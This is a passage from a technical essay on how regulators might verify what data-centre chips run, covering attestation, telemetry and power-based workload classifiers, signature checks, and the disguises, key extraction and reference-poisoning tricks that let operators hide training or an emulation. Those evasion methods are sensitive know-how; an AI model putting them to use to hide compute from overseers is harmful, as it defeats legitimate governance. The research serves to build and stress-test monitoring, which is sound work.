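4. The program loads the mind file, hashes it and places H(N ‖ M₀) in a part of the report that software can fill as it likes.
5. The processor signs the report, and the regulator checks the signature, the certificates, the software measurements and H(N ‖ M₀).

The regulator has different reasons to trust the two hashes, because the hardware measured the program but the program measured the mind file. The regulator can rely on M₀ only because it has reviewed the program and knows that the program hashes whatever it loads. If the mind file is spread across thousands of chips, each server could hash its own part and the regulator could check those hashes against a list.

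The report goes out of date almost at once because a running emulation keeps changing its own state. The regulator knows which program started and which mind it started from, but no later state will hash to M₀. If the operator saves the lawyer's state at the end of the day and restarts her the next morning, the regulator won't recognize the new file's hash and can't tell from it whether the file holds the same lawyer or somebody else. A program that loaded only M₀ would avoid this problem, but the lawyer would start every morning with no memory of the day before.

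The program could instead sign a statement that state S₁ came from M₀, another that S₂ came from S₁, and so on. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method for AI models, in which a TEE loads a model, compresses it and signs a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the compressed copy. Each statement would take some time to produce. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a speed of about 10 gigabytes a second over the encrypted link between processor and GPU. At that rate, copying out the full memory of an H200 would take about 14 seconds, which is tolerable once a day but not after every step.

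Even a perfect record of descent does not limit the number of copies. Two servers could load S₁ and each produce a valid report. The regulator would notice if it received both reports, but an operator with a hidden copy would not ask for a report on it. One remedy is to encrypt the mind file and control the key. The RFC describes manufacturers that release the key to a machine-learning model only after a device passes attestation, and a regulator could release the key to each saved state only once. Encryption works only if no unencrypted copy exists, and the project that scanned the lawyer's brain would presumably have one.

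Unreported chips would also need some other control. O'Gara and colleagues discuss chips that would need a regulator's licence and would stop after a set amount of computation unless the owner renewed the licence. The regulator could make renewal depend on a valid report, so an operator could not keep using such chips indefinitely without reporting.

### Why a valid report may reveal little

The example depended on a program that the regulator had reviewed and that hashed everything it loaded. Most AI servers do not work this way. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* and *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) both note that customers can run their existing programs on Nvidia's confidential GPUs without changing them. This is convenient, but the verifier learns very little about what is running. A typical virtual machine might contain an operating system, Nvidia's driver and a general-purpose programming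 environment such as Python. The processor measures these at the start, and the hashes match the reference values. The report is the same whether the user then loads a weather model, a language model or an emulation.

One way to close this gap is to build a virtual machine that contains a single program and has no way to add another, whether by remote login or by update. Another is to have the programming environment hash each new program into a register before running it, as Intel's design allows. The verifier would then have to review the environment and be confident that it always does this, even when a user tries to bypass it.

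Even if every program were hashed, the verifier would also need to recognise the hashes of the data files, because data can determine what a program does, as with the general-purpose brain simulator. An AI inference server likewise has the same hash whether it answers customers' questions with a chatbot or runs networks trained to imitate one person's neurons. An operator could also put an emulation inside a file that a permitted program treats as ordinary input, if that program is flexible enough to run it.

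A matching hash helps only if somebody has examined the program behind it, for example in an audit. The Trusted Computing Group, a trade body that maintains many attestation standards, makes this argument in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026). Since nobody can audit everything, it suggests that one audit could serve all of a vendor's cloud customers, or that vendors could publish their deployed software for public inspection. A public log that nobody can alter afterwards would then stop an operator from quietly installing a malicious version, though it would not guarantee that anyone had inspected the software. The group also concedes that an unexplained hash has no value if a state forces the cloud provider to install a compromised version.

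The same problem would arise each time developers fixed a bug in emulation software, because every new version has a new hash. A regulator with a short list of approved programs would have to review changes quickly to keep up, and operators would have good commercial reasons to complain whenever it did not. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that some checks could run inside the TEE alongside the customer's program, which might reduce how much the regulator has to know in advance.

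### What attestation costs

Producing a signature takes little computation, and Nvidia says that attestation adds no delay to individual AI requests once the workload is running. Keeping the program inside a protected environment adds more overhead. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, ran the same AI jobs with and without the protection on one server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. They did not measure attestation or the time to start the virtual machine.

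Well-configured inference ran about 1–3% slower with the protection on. Training on eight GPUs ran 10–13% slower because the GPUs had to encrypt the data they exchanged. Badly configured inference software lost 30–40% of its speed. In tests on a single GPU, the main cause was that protection made the software wait for each new piece of text to be copied back to the processor, which delayed the scheduling of later steps. The processor must also encrypt the instructions it sends to a GPU, so starting one small GPU program took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without it. In an artificial test with 181 such starts per step, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long. When Asad and Grunseid bundled the whole step into one instruction, protection made it take only 1.04 times as long.

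These delays could matter much more for an emulation. At normal speed, each 0.1-millisecond step must finish within 100 microseconds. If the program started three small GPU programs per step, to update the neurons, deliver the spikes and collect outgoing messages, protection would add about 37 microseconds. On the full eight-GPU server each start took about 31 microseconds, so three would use nearly the whole step. Bundling should help, as it did for language models, but only between exchanges with other servers. Encryption also adds a fixed 3 to 6 microseconds to each small transfer between processor and GPU, and an emulation would send many small messages. These estimates are extrapolated from language models, and nobody has run a spiking simulation under these conditions. An operator could avoid the problem by running the emulation more slowly.

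*Attestable Audits* reports a much higher cost for a different kind of job. In its prototype, a company that will not reveal its AI model and an auditor who will not reveal the test each send encrypted files to a TEE. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement that ties the hashes of the model, test code and test data to the result. A user who later talks to the model can check that it is the one that passed. Schnabl and colleagues built the prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which do not have GPUs, so they ran a compressed version of a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, on an ordinary processor.

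They report that this cost 2.2 times as much as inference on an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as inference on a GPU. The second figure appears too low. In their price table, generating 100,000 tokens (words or word fragments) cost $5.80 in the TEE, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on a GPU. The TEE therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, and 21.7 is the ratio between the ordinary processor and the GPU. Most of the gap comes from the lack of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version on confidential GPUs could reduce the overhead to about 5 times.

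False alarms can also be expensive. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one faulty attestation result could lead to hardware worth millions of dollars being condemned. Large AI computers need nearly every component to work, so widespread attestation failures could leave a whole machine idle. A regulator who shut down an emulation whenever attestation failed would have to be sure that most failures were not caused by bugs.

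### When the owner is the suspect

Cloud companies sell TEEs mainly to tenants who don't want to trust the operator. This arrangement suits a rule that targets tenants, because tenants cannot touch the hardware and an operator who wants to obey the rule can refuse to run any virtual machine that lacks an approved measurement.

The problem is much worse if the operator is the suspect. Birkholz and colleagues note that a device's owner often must not be able to extract its signing key, because anyone who has the key can forge Evidence. In 2025, researchers used cheap equipment and physical access to extract attestation keys from current server processors, for example in Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*. An operator with such a key could sign a report for software that never ran. The report would carry the right nonce and valid certificates, so the verifier could not tell it from a genuine one until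 the manufacturer learned of the theft and revoked the certificate.

A cloud company that did this to its customers would risk its business. An operator hiding an emulation would have plenty of time alone with its machines and could practise on spares. It would have to deceive the verifier only about the servers running the emulation.

Intel and AMD say their security guarantees do not cover physical attacks of this kind. Gu and colleagues describe a similar limit for Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia's designers assume that an attacker may tap the link to the processor, replace firmware or remove the GPU, but will not open the chip package and probe the connections inside. According to *Confidential LLM Inference*, the H100 does not encrypt its memory or the links between GPUs, but the later Blackwell generation encrypts both. That change came before the 2025 key extractions, and it does not protect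 the processor's key, on which the virtual machine's attestation depends.

O'Gara and colleagues list better tamper-proofing as a research problem, and want it to resist states if possible. In the meantime, a verifier could restrict physical access with seals, cameras or inspections. According to the RFC, a device on one's own premises may also deserve more trust than an identical device held by somebody else. But with a hostile owner, somebody would probably have to visit the device, which removes the main appeal of remote attestation.

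The verifier must also trust the manufacturer, which controls the root certificate and could in principle certify a device that does not exist. The security firm Census Labs tested Intel's and Nvidia's attestation together on Google's cloud and found that the main steps worked as expected but relied on firmware that outsiders could not check. It also found that the signing process concentrated trust in the vendors. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the same job on several companies' hardware, so that each party can choose which result to believe. This protects the result better, but it also makes the job's secrets easier to steal, because breaking any one of the TEEs is enough to leak them.

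That suggestion may help two states that distrust each other only if each trusts at least one supplier. The Trusted Computing Group adds that cloud providers increasingly make their own chips, so the same company vouches for the hardware and operates it. If the rule applies to that company, it is the Endorser of the hardware used to check its own compliance.

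## Inferring the type of workload from telemetry and power draw

Attestation does little for a verifier who does not recognise a program's hash or cannot trust the hardware that signs the report. The verifier can still try to infer what type of job a chip is running from signals such as its power draw. This is called workload classification, and it requires no access to the program. Three studies from 2026 tested it as a way to detect AI training, because most proposed rules on AI computing apply to large training runs.

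### How a classifier learns from recordings

A researcher runs many jobs of known type, records signals from the chip during each, and labels every recording "training", "inference" or something else. A program cuts the recordings into short windows and reduces each window to a list of numbers called features, such as the average power, how much the power varied and whether any pattern repeated. A learning algorithm then looks for combinations of features that distinguish the types of job.

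Two of the three studies relied mainly on a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a window, such as whether the power varied by more than some amount, and then assigns a label. The trees learn from different random portions of the examples, so they tend to make different mistakes, and the forest combines their votes. The verifier flags a window when the vote for training passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more training but causes more false alarms.

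The researcher has to test the forest on recordings it was not trained on. If it was trained on nine recordings of a job and tested on a tenth, a good score shows only that it can identify jobs it was trained on. Holding out every recording of a job, a chip model or a disguise is a harder test and closer to a verifier's situation.

An ordinary random forest also assigns every workload one of the labels in its training data. It can't mark a workload as unlike all of its training examples, which might be the right description of a brain emulation.

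### Why training stands out

Inference consists of a forward pass, which runs data through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which works back through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, and then an optimizer update, which applies the changes. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much as running inference on it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that this helps the verifier, because an operator can spread the extra energy this takes over a longer period or train less, but cannot train without it.

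A power reading is not enough to determine how much text a chip processed, because one inference job could process three times as much text as another with the same energy. Other simple measures have similar problems. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100, and 101 of them had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range for training. They concluded that a classifier needs to use changes in the signals over time.

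The optimizer update in training reads and rewrites parameters while doing little arithmetic with each, so memory speed probably limits it and the chip briefly draws less power. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this dip most distinguished training from inference.

Chips that train a model together alternate between computing and communicating. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle as lasting roughly one second. The chips compute for 55–80% of it, then draw about 30% less power while they combine their results. Every chip waits for the slowest, so their power draw rises and falls together. The combined swing of N synchronized chips is N times that of one chip, compared with only about √N times if the chips were independent. For 10,000 chips, that is 10,000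 times instead of 100, so the rhythm should be detectable from outside the building.

### Nine counters read once a second

Software can read an Nvidia GPU's management counters through the Nvidia Management Library (NVML) without slowing the job. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of them once a second. These measure how busy the GPU's processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the CPU.

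They made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, totaling about 117 GPU-hours. Of these, 867 were training (421 of them disguised), 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. They computed 166 features for each window and trained a forest of 400 decision trees.

The version proposed for deployment has two stages. The first separates AI from other work, and the second separates training from inference. The second stage uses the shapes and rhythms of the power, memory use and clock speed signals, not their absolute levels. This keeps it from just learning how much power a particular chip draws, and makes it harder to evade by matching a typical inference level.

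On 30-second windows the classifier was 98.2% accurate. It detected 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the rest as training. That false-positive rate would be a problem for a verifier monitoring thousands of chips, most of which aren't doing training. Shortening the window to five seconds barely reduced accuracy.

The 98.2% was measured on held-out runs, so the training examples could include other runs of the same job. When Rahman and Tajdari held out whole jobs, using only undisguised ones, accuracy averaged 97.6%. The method also transferred well to new hardware when the training examples were varied. A forest trained on eight GPU models was more than 99% accurate on the ninth, but one trained on a single consumer card often scored below 50% on data-centre chips.

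All the experiments ran on at most eight GPUs in one machine, and every chip was an Nvidia model released since 2020. The largest training runs use thousands of chips across many machines. Rahman and Tajdari expect these runs to be at least as distinctive, because their chips communicate so much, but did not test any.

### A probe on one chip's power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second. The probe detects changes in the current but not its steady level, so the classifier could use only the variation.

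The dataset has 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each during inference and three kinds of training, plus 25 non-AI workloads. A two-stage forest classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it was not trained on, compared with 55% for always answering "training". Accuracy was still about 95% with only one reading in 256, and almost all of the signal lay below 20 kilohertz, so a cheaper instrument might do nearly as well.

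The recordings made the verifier's task easier in some ways. Every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update, whereas a very large model might go longer than five seconds between updates. The inference recordings contained only forward passes over blocks of text, without the word-by-word generation that a chatbot spends much of its time on. Everything ran on one H200, so it is unclear how well the classifier would work on another.

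### A meter for the whole building

One meter on a building's power supply would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. Kimpson and colleagues studied how well such a meter might work, but only in simulation. Their model of training power comes from published research on grid stability. They built their model of inference power from how serving systems schedule requests, and have not checked it against real measurements.

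Their method looks for the rhythm of computing and communicating. This is harder than looking for a fixed frequency, because the rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down. They divide a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measure the power at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. Then they find the path through the frames that has the highest score,

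V = (1/36) · [ΣL − Σ|change in frequency|],

where L is the logarithm of a frequency's strength relative to the median in its frame. The second sum charges one unit for each step to a neighbouring frequency between frames. A real rhythm scores well because the path can follow it as it drifts. With random fluctuations, the path has to keep jumping to stay on a strong frequency, which costs more than it gains.

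At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this method caught at least 96% of training runs that made no attempt to hide, however much their rhythm drifted. A simple search for a fixed frequency caught 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 59% of those with a slight drift. The meter needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, because averaging over a full second smooths away most of the rhythm.

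A 1% false-alarm rate is still too high for continuous use, because a day contains 288 five-minute windows and an innocent site would average about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows. For each window they calculate p, roughly the chance that an innocent window would score at least as high, and convert it to e = 1/(2√p). They multiply the e values as the day goes on and raise an alarm if the product exceeds 1,000. For an innocent site with independent windows, the chance of this ever happening is at most one in a thousand. They simulated 2,000 innocent days and got three alarms.

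### What disguises achieve and what they cost

Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds, retraining the classifier on the new disguises after each round. In the last round, they gave the evader full knowledge of the previous classifier. To estimate how the classifier would handle a new family of disguise, they left out each family in turn, trained the classifier on the rest, and tested it on the one left out. The average accuracy was 95.2%, or 92.2% including the disguises from the last round. Gargiulo and Kulp ran a similar test on four disguises and also measured how much each slowed training, using four of their models.

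| Type of disguise | Signal | Caught by a classifier trained on no disguises | Caught after training on other disguises | Loss of training speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing how busy the chip appears | Chip counters | 0–96% | 59–100% | Not measured |
| Using less memory | Chip counters | 18% | 98% | Not measured |
| Imitating other jobs | Chip counters | 18–36% | 99–100% | Not measured |
| Making training resemble inference | Chip counters | 52–100% | 87–100% | Not measured |
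| Combinations | Chip counters | 19–100% | 98–100% | Not measured |
| Spreading the signs over several GPUs | Chip counters | 72–100% | 99.6–100% | Not measured |
| Designed with knowledge of the classifier | Chip counters | Not tested | 43–87% | Not measured |
| Breaking up the optimizer update | Power probe | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttling the chip | Power probe | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Diluting training with inference | Power probe | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
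| Diluting a small-update form of training | Power probe | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

The ranges for the counters cover different disguises, while the ranges for the probe's detection rates are statistical intervals over the 17 models. The classifier trained without disguised jobs did badly against many of the disguises, so published accuracy on undisguised jobs is weak evidence of how well a classifier would identify a job that an operator is trying to hide.

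The hardest disguise to detect in both studies used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common technique that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. LoRA's optimizer update is short and easy to miss among other work. Gargiulo and Kulp raised the detection rate for this disguise from 48–88% to at least 98% by adding a rule that looks directly for the dip in power. They set the rule's threshold so that it added no false alarms on their own recordings, but it did add some on recordings that were not used to set the threshold. They also wrote the rule after seeing what the classifier had missed, so the 98% does not measure how well it would detect a new disguise. LoRA also limits what training can change in the model, which is a disadvantage for an evader in addition to the loss of speed.

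Several of the disguises that Rahman and Tajdari tried kept the main processor busy, and its power does not appear in the GPU's counters. They measured the total power draw of a desktop computer with an ordinary smart plug. Normal AI and scientific jobs drew 68–80 watts more than the GPU's own reading, while these disguises drew 180–230 watts more. A verifier with both GPU counters and wall-power readings could catch some evaders that it would miss with either one alone.

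Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight strategies for hiding training from a building's power meter, at 46 settings. Their detection method caught at least 95% of windows in 43 of them. Irregular timing hid at most 24% of windows, and the setting that hid the most made training take 2.6 times as long. Varying the amount of work in each training step hid many more windows without slowing the chips, but the model learned less from the same data. When they trained a small language model this way, one version that hid 55% of windows needed 267% more data and computing to reach the same quality, and another that hid 73% needed 93% more.

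With longer monitoring, the combined test flagged every run using the first version of the disguise within six hours, and 87% of runs using the second version within a day. For most of the remaining runs, the evidence was not growing, so more days would not have helped. The disguise happened to suit those runs' rhythms and worked in nearly every window.

These disguises are easier to compare by the total chip time they require. One that cuts training speed by 28% requires about 1.4 times as much, and one that cuts it by 69% requires 3.3 times as much. The two that worked best against the building's meter required 1.9 and 3.7 times as much. A company renting chips by the hour might well give up at that price. A government that wanted a secret model badly enough might buy more chips, although the extra chips would be harder to hide.

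### Who produces the readings

A tenant cannot alter the GPU's counters, but an operator can report false numbers or replay an old recording of innocent work. Rahman and Tajdari therefore list three things that a deployed system would need:

- a way to read the counters that the operator cannot tamper with, for example through protected firmware
- readings signed with a key held in the hardware and tied to a nonce
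- attestation of the monitoring software, including the classifier, so that nobody can swap in a version that labels everything as inference

These readings depend on the same hardware security as remote attestation, so an operator who extracted the signing key could forge them too. But the verifier would only need to recognise the hash of its own monitor, whatever programs the customers run.

Gargiulo and Kulp's probe avoids the problem because the verifier owns it and measures directly. Fooling it requires changing what the chip does. But the verifier needs physical access to the hardware, tamper protection for the probe and, probably, a continuous presence on site. On the earlier estimate, an emulation would fill 7,000 to 21,000 H200s, so a verifier is unlikely to attach a probe to every chip.

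Probing a sample of the chips might be enough. If 7,000 of a site's 100,000 chips ran an emulation, 40 randomly placed probes would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. But the operator can see the probes and would move the emulation to other chips unless the verifier kept moving the probes without warning.

A meter for the whole building is the simplest to install and protect, but the operator controls everything behind it. Kimpson and colleagues did not model an operator with enough energy storage to smooth out the load completely. Data centres may have legitimate reasons to install such storage, because swings in their power draw cause problems for the grid. The verifier could measure between the storage and the chips instead, but that would put the meter further inside the operator's premises.

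### Timing a chip's answers to puzzles

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) considers a verifier who trusts neither the server nor the GPU. They note that someone who controls the server can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. Instead of relying on those counters, the verifier sends the GPU a puzzle containing a fresh random number and times the answer. A GPU that is busy with something else takes longer.

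They tested four types of puzzle:

1. The GPU searches for an input whose hash falls below a target. If each guess has probability p of success, it needs 1/p guesses on average, so the verifier can set the difficulty. Luck makes individual times vary widely, and the verifier needs many samples.
2. The GPU carries out calculations that each depend on the previous one. It can't speed up a chain by splitting it among its many units, so the times are much more predictable.
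3. The GPU multiplies large tables of numbers, which occupies the specialised units that do most of the work in AI.
4. The GPU keeps a large block of random data in its memory and must answer questions at unpredictable moments that require reading it.

The last puzzle detects whether something else has taken over the memory. In a test with 60 gigabytes of random data on an H100, answers came more than 350 milliseconds later when the data had moved to the server's main memory. A language model with 72 billion parameters could not fit beside the data and caused a visible delay. The other puzzles slowed down noticeably when the GPU was also running a language model, and they slowed the model too. The memory puzzle, which runs only occasionally, hardly affected the model's speed.

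All of this shows only how busy the chip is, not what type of job it is doing. Monfared and colleagues set no thresholds and measured no detection or false-alarm rates. They also acknowledge that another GPU of the same model could answer on the suspect's behalf. An operator with spare H100s could use them to solve the puzzles while the other chips ran an emulation, unless the verifier challenged every chip at once.

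Still, the memory puzzle could hinder an emulation, which needs memory more than anything else. If random data filled 60 of an H100's usual 80 gigabytes, an emulation would need about four times as many chips. Legitimate jobs would lose the same memory, so the verifier could reasonably require the puzzle only on chips that are supposed to be idle or lightly used.

Other instruments give more detail but slow the job far more. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used Nvidia's profiling software, which programmers normally use to find out why their code is slow. According to Rahman and Tajdari, *Wave* reads 24 counters for every small program the GPU runs, and identified families of AI inference with 87–93% accuracy. They report that it adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a job takes 13 to 54 times as long. That is too slow for continuous use, but an inspector might profile a suspicious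 job for a few seconds. Detailed counters might also be better than NVML for detecting emulations, because scattered memory reads are among the more distinctive features of a spiking simulation.

### Would any of this recognise an emulation?

None of the three studies of training lists a brain simulation among its workloads. The scientific jobs that Rahman and Tajdari name are fast Fourier transforms, which break a signal into its frequencies, and n-body simulation, which calculates the forces between many objects. Gargiulo and Kulp's non-AI recordings are of an idle GPU and of short operations repeated in a loop. A few of these operations resemble parts of a spiking simulation, such as reading from or writing to random places in memory and multiplying by a table that is mostly zeros. But a spiking simulation combines such operations with neuron updates and constant small messages, and nobody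 has recorded a whole one with these instruments.

A running biophysical emulation would lack the backward pass and optimizer update that make training easy to spot. A classifier could plausibly detect the earlier fitting of the emulation's parameters, but the verifier would still have to find out what the project was training.

A random forest would still have to give the emulation one of its labels, and it is hard to guess which. The first stage of Rahman and Tajdari's system relies heavily on memory use, power and how busy the arithmetic units are. An emulation would fill the memory, like a large AI model, but leave most of the arithmetic units idle. The system might label it inference or non-AI work, and a rule against unlicensed training would cover neither.

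The building's meter has a different problem. It detects a load that rises and falls about once a second, whatever the cause. Kimpson and colleagues demonstrated this with five simulated loads that were not training a model. One was a non-AI program with a cycle similar to training's, another was inference with requests arriving at regular intervals, and a third was a chip's power controller switching back and forth. The other two did most of the work of training without updating a model. Three classifiers labelled at least 97% of the recordings of each load as training. Better analysis would not solve this, because any classifier must label two jobs with the same power readings the same way.

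That meter would be thousands of times too slow to detect the steps of an emulation running at normal speed, but it might detect slower rhythms in the emulated brain. During deep sleep, large parts of the cortex alternate between activity and silence roughly once a second. Power use in an event-based emulation might follow this rhythm, so a sleeping emulation could conceivably look like a training run on the meter. The signal would disappear if the emulation woke up or ran ten times faster. This is a guess based on how such simulations work, and a rule could hardly depend on it.

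A probe on each chip looks more promising. Golosio and colleagues ran a macaque model that took 15 seconds to simulate each second of brain activity in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or about 670 steps a second. Both this rate and the 10,000 steps a second of a normal-speed emulation fall within the frequency range where Gargiulo and Kulp found most of the signal. It is unknown whether the stages of a step differ enough in power draw to show up. This would be easy to test, since NEST GPU already runs on ordinary data-centre GPUs and each recording takes five seconds.

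A classifier trained on such recordings would presumably learn to recognise spiking simulations. It would then flag neuroscientists' models as readily as an emulated person, and it would probably miss emulations built from trained networks, whose activity should look like inference. The classifier might be more useful at a site licensed only for AI work, where any workload classified as non-AI would be suspicious. A signature check would go further by flagging departures from recordings of declared work, and it would need no examples of emulations.

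The cost of disguise may also matter less for emulations than for training. If unrestricted copying pushed wages down to the cost of hardware, as Shulman and Hanson expect, a hidden copy that needed twice the hardware would lose money. But if a cap on copying kept wages up, and an emulated lawyer earned five times what her hardware cost, an operator could spend three times the normal amount on hardware for a disguised copy and still profit.

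## Checking power draw against declared work

A signature check needs recordings only of permitted work, not of emulations. The operator declares which jobs a chip will run, and the verifier records the chip's electrical activity during those jobs. A monitor then flags any later activity that departs from the recordings, whether or not that activity is forbidden.

This change helps detect emulations, because an undeclared emulation should set off the monitor whether it solves equations for each neuron or runs trained networks, as long as its activity differs from that of the declared jobs. It also makes hiding harder, because a disguised job has to look like one of a few particular jobs on that particular chip, whereas it could fool a classifier that looks for training just by looking unlike training.

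Scher and Thiergart described the method in a 2025 report on verifying AI agreements. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested it with a sensor outside the chip and found no earlier test of that kind. Kimpson points out that abnormal activity is hard to detect when permitted activity is open-ended, so an agreement would have to require operators to declare every job. This might be feasible for a company that runs only its own models, but probably not for a cloud provider whose tenants run whatever they like.

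### Learning what declared work looks like

Kimpson clamped a current probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's around the auxiliary power cable of one H200 and sampled the current about 200,000 times a second. Over several days Kimpson recorded 62 runs, totalling 23.4 hours. All the AI jobs used a language model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

The declared work consisted of idling, reading prompts (prefill), and generating text one word fragment at a time (decode). Kimpson also recorded ordinary training, training disguised in five ways, and non-AI jobs, but the model behind the check was trained only on declared work.

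That model is an isolation forest of 500 trees. Each tree takes a sample of the recorded windows and splits them at random until every window is on its own. Unusual windows take fewer splits to isolate, so the average number of splits measures how much a new window differs from the declared work. Kimpson used five-second windows, each reduced to 25 features of the current's rhythm and variability.

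Kimpson used a second recording of declared work, made on a different day, to set the threshold so that 5% of that recording's windows scored above it. The two recordings together make up the reference. The monitor scores a new window every second and raises an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows are above the threshold. The alarm ends after five windows in a row are below it.

### What the check caught

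The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows in every group of disguised training, although the forest was fitted without any examples of training. It flagged every window of the hardest disguise, co-location, in which training runs as a second program beside the declared inference and the chip switches rapidly between them. However, these detection rates come from recordings that Kimpson used during development. Only the false-alarm rates and the results of continuous monitoring come from a day held back for testing.

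On that day, the chip ran bursts of training, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes, hidden between periods of inference. The monitor detected all 188 bursts that the recordings captured in full, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The false-alarm result offers limited reassurance because the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and ran declared inference for only 28 minutes. There were no alarms during inference, but so short a test is statistically compatible with as many as 6.3 an hour. Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 800 an hour at a site with 7,000 monitored chips.

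A verifier looking for emulations might get around this, because a human emulation would occupy thousands of chips at once. The verifier could ignore alarms on single chips and respond only when, say, a hundred chips raised one together. Nobody has tested this rule. It would remove false alarms with unrelated causes, but not those with a shared cause, such as a software update that changed the activity of every chip on the same day.

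Kimpson also trained a classifier on labelled recordings from the same chip. It detected nearly as much hidden training but raised three false alarms in the 28 minutes of inference. Classifiers trained on other recordings did worse. Kimpson rebuilt the classifier that Gargiulo and Kulp had trained with disguised examples, and it labelled every prefill window as training. Their version without disguised examples handled prefill well but missed every window of one co-located run.

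### Loud and silent failure

The check can fail when its reference is incomplete or corrupt, and the verifier will not always notice. Kimpson calls a failure loud if it causes alarms on declared work, and silent if the monitor misses hidden training and raises no such alarms.

Leaving a job out of the reference usually causes an obvious failure. Kimpson built a reference from decode recordings alone, as might happen if inspectors forgot to record an idle chip. The monitor was useless because it was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

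Kimpson then added idle windows to the recording that sets the threshold, but not to the one used to train the forest. The forest therefore still gave idle windows high anomaly scores, which raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786, above the scores of hidden training. The monitor missed all 188 bursts and raised no alarm during declared inference, so to a verifier it would have looked like a working monitor.

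An operator could deliberately cause the same kind of failure by running forbidden work while the verifier makes the reference. The table shows how little would be needed.

| Fault in the reference | Hidden training | Declared work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All 188 bursts caught | One alarm in 8.8 hours | None |
| Idle missing from both recordings | Caught, but usually during an existing alarm | Almost constant alarm when idle | Loud |
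| Idle only in the threshold recording | All 188 bursts missed | No alarms | Silent |
| 90 seconds of training in a 28-minute threshold recording | Hardest co-located run missed entirely | Fewer windows flagged than before | Silent |
| About 4 minutes of training added to a 57-minute learning recording | Full fine-tuning missed; LoRA still caught | Fewer windows flagged than before | Silent |

The 90 seconds make up about 5% of the threshold recording, which is the share of windows that Kimpson allowed to score above the threshold. Once training fills that share, the threshold rises into the range of training scores. Adding training to the learning recording instead makes the forest score training as normal. This depends on the type of training, since the forest that had learned full fine-tuning (further training of all of a model's parameters) still scored LoRA, the small-update form of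 training, as abnormal.

The same trick should work for an emulation. An operator who ran one for a few minutes while the verifier was recording could get it accepted as part of the declared work. The verifier therefore has to know what the chip is doing during the recording, which is the problem the signature check was supposed to solve. Kimpson's recordings were all made honestly, so the study does not show how to do this with an uncooperative operator. Kimpson compares the difficulty to inspecting nuclear warheads against a template, where the hard part is proving that the warhead used as the template is real.

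Baker and colleagues suggested recording the permitted work on the verifier's own chips instead. That would stop the operator from interfering, but the recordings would have to match the operator's chips, and Kimpson tested only the chip that made the reference. Recordings also vary from day to day. A reference made from about four minutes of decode on one day flagged 29% of decode windows from other days and 11% from the rest of the same run. The full reference, which covered several days, flagged 0.6% of decode on the test day.

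### Testing the monitor with known work

A verifier can look for silent failures by running a job that should trigger an alarm, which is called a positive control. In the case where idle windows had raised the threshold, a sound monitor flagged 100% of ordinary training windows and the broken one flagged 0.17%, so a single test run would have exposed the fault.

A test job of ordinary training would not have exposed the 90 seconds of training in the recording used to set the threshold. That monitor still flagged more than 99.6% of ordinary training, even though it missed the hardest co-located run completely. Ordinary training differs enough from declared inference to stay above a slightly raised threshold, while training mixed with inference is similar enough to fall below it. A test job is informative only if it resembles the declared work as closely as the hidden job does.

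This somewhat reduces the method's advantage for emulations. A verifier can build the check without an emulation, but cannot test it properly without something like one. The best available substitute would probably be a spiking simulation run alongside the declared inference, at several shares of the chip's time. If the check caught all of these, it would probably catch a similar emulation, but it might miss one built from trained networks or one adjusted to resemble the declared work.

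### What an alarm would reveal

An alarm shows that the chip did something unlike its declared work, not that it did anything forbidden. Undeclared non-AI jobs kept Kimpson's monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. They scored in the same range as training, between 0.66 and 0.71, so a verifier could not tell from the score whether a job was training, a physics simulation or an emulation. The check also flagged runs that did all the work of training but discarded every update. Kimpson suggests treating an alarm as nuclear inspectors treat an anomaly, which calls for investigation but may have an innocent explanation.

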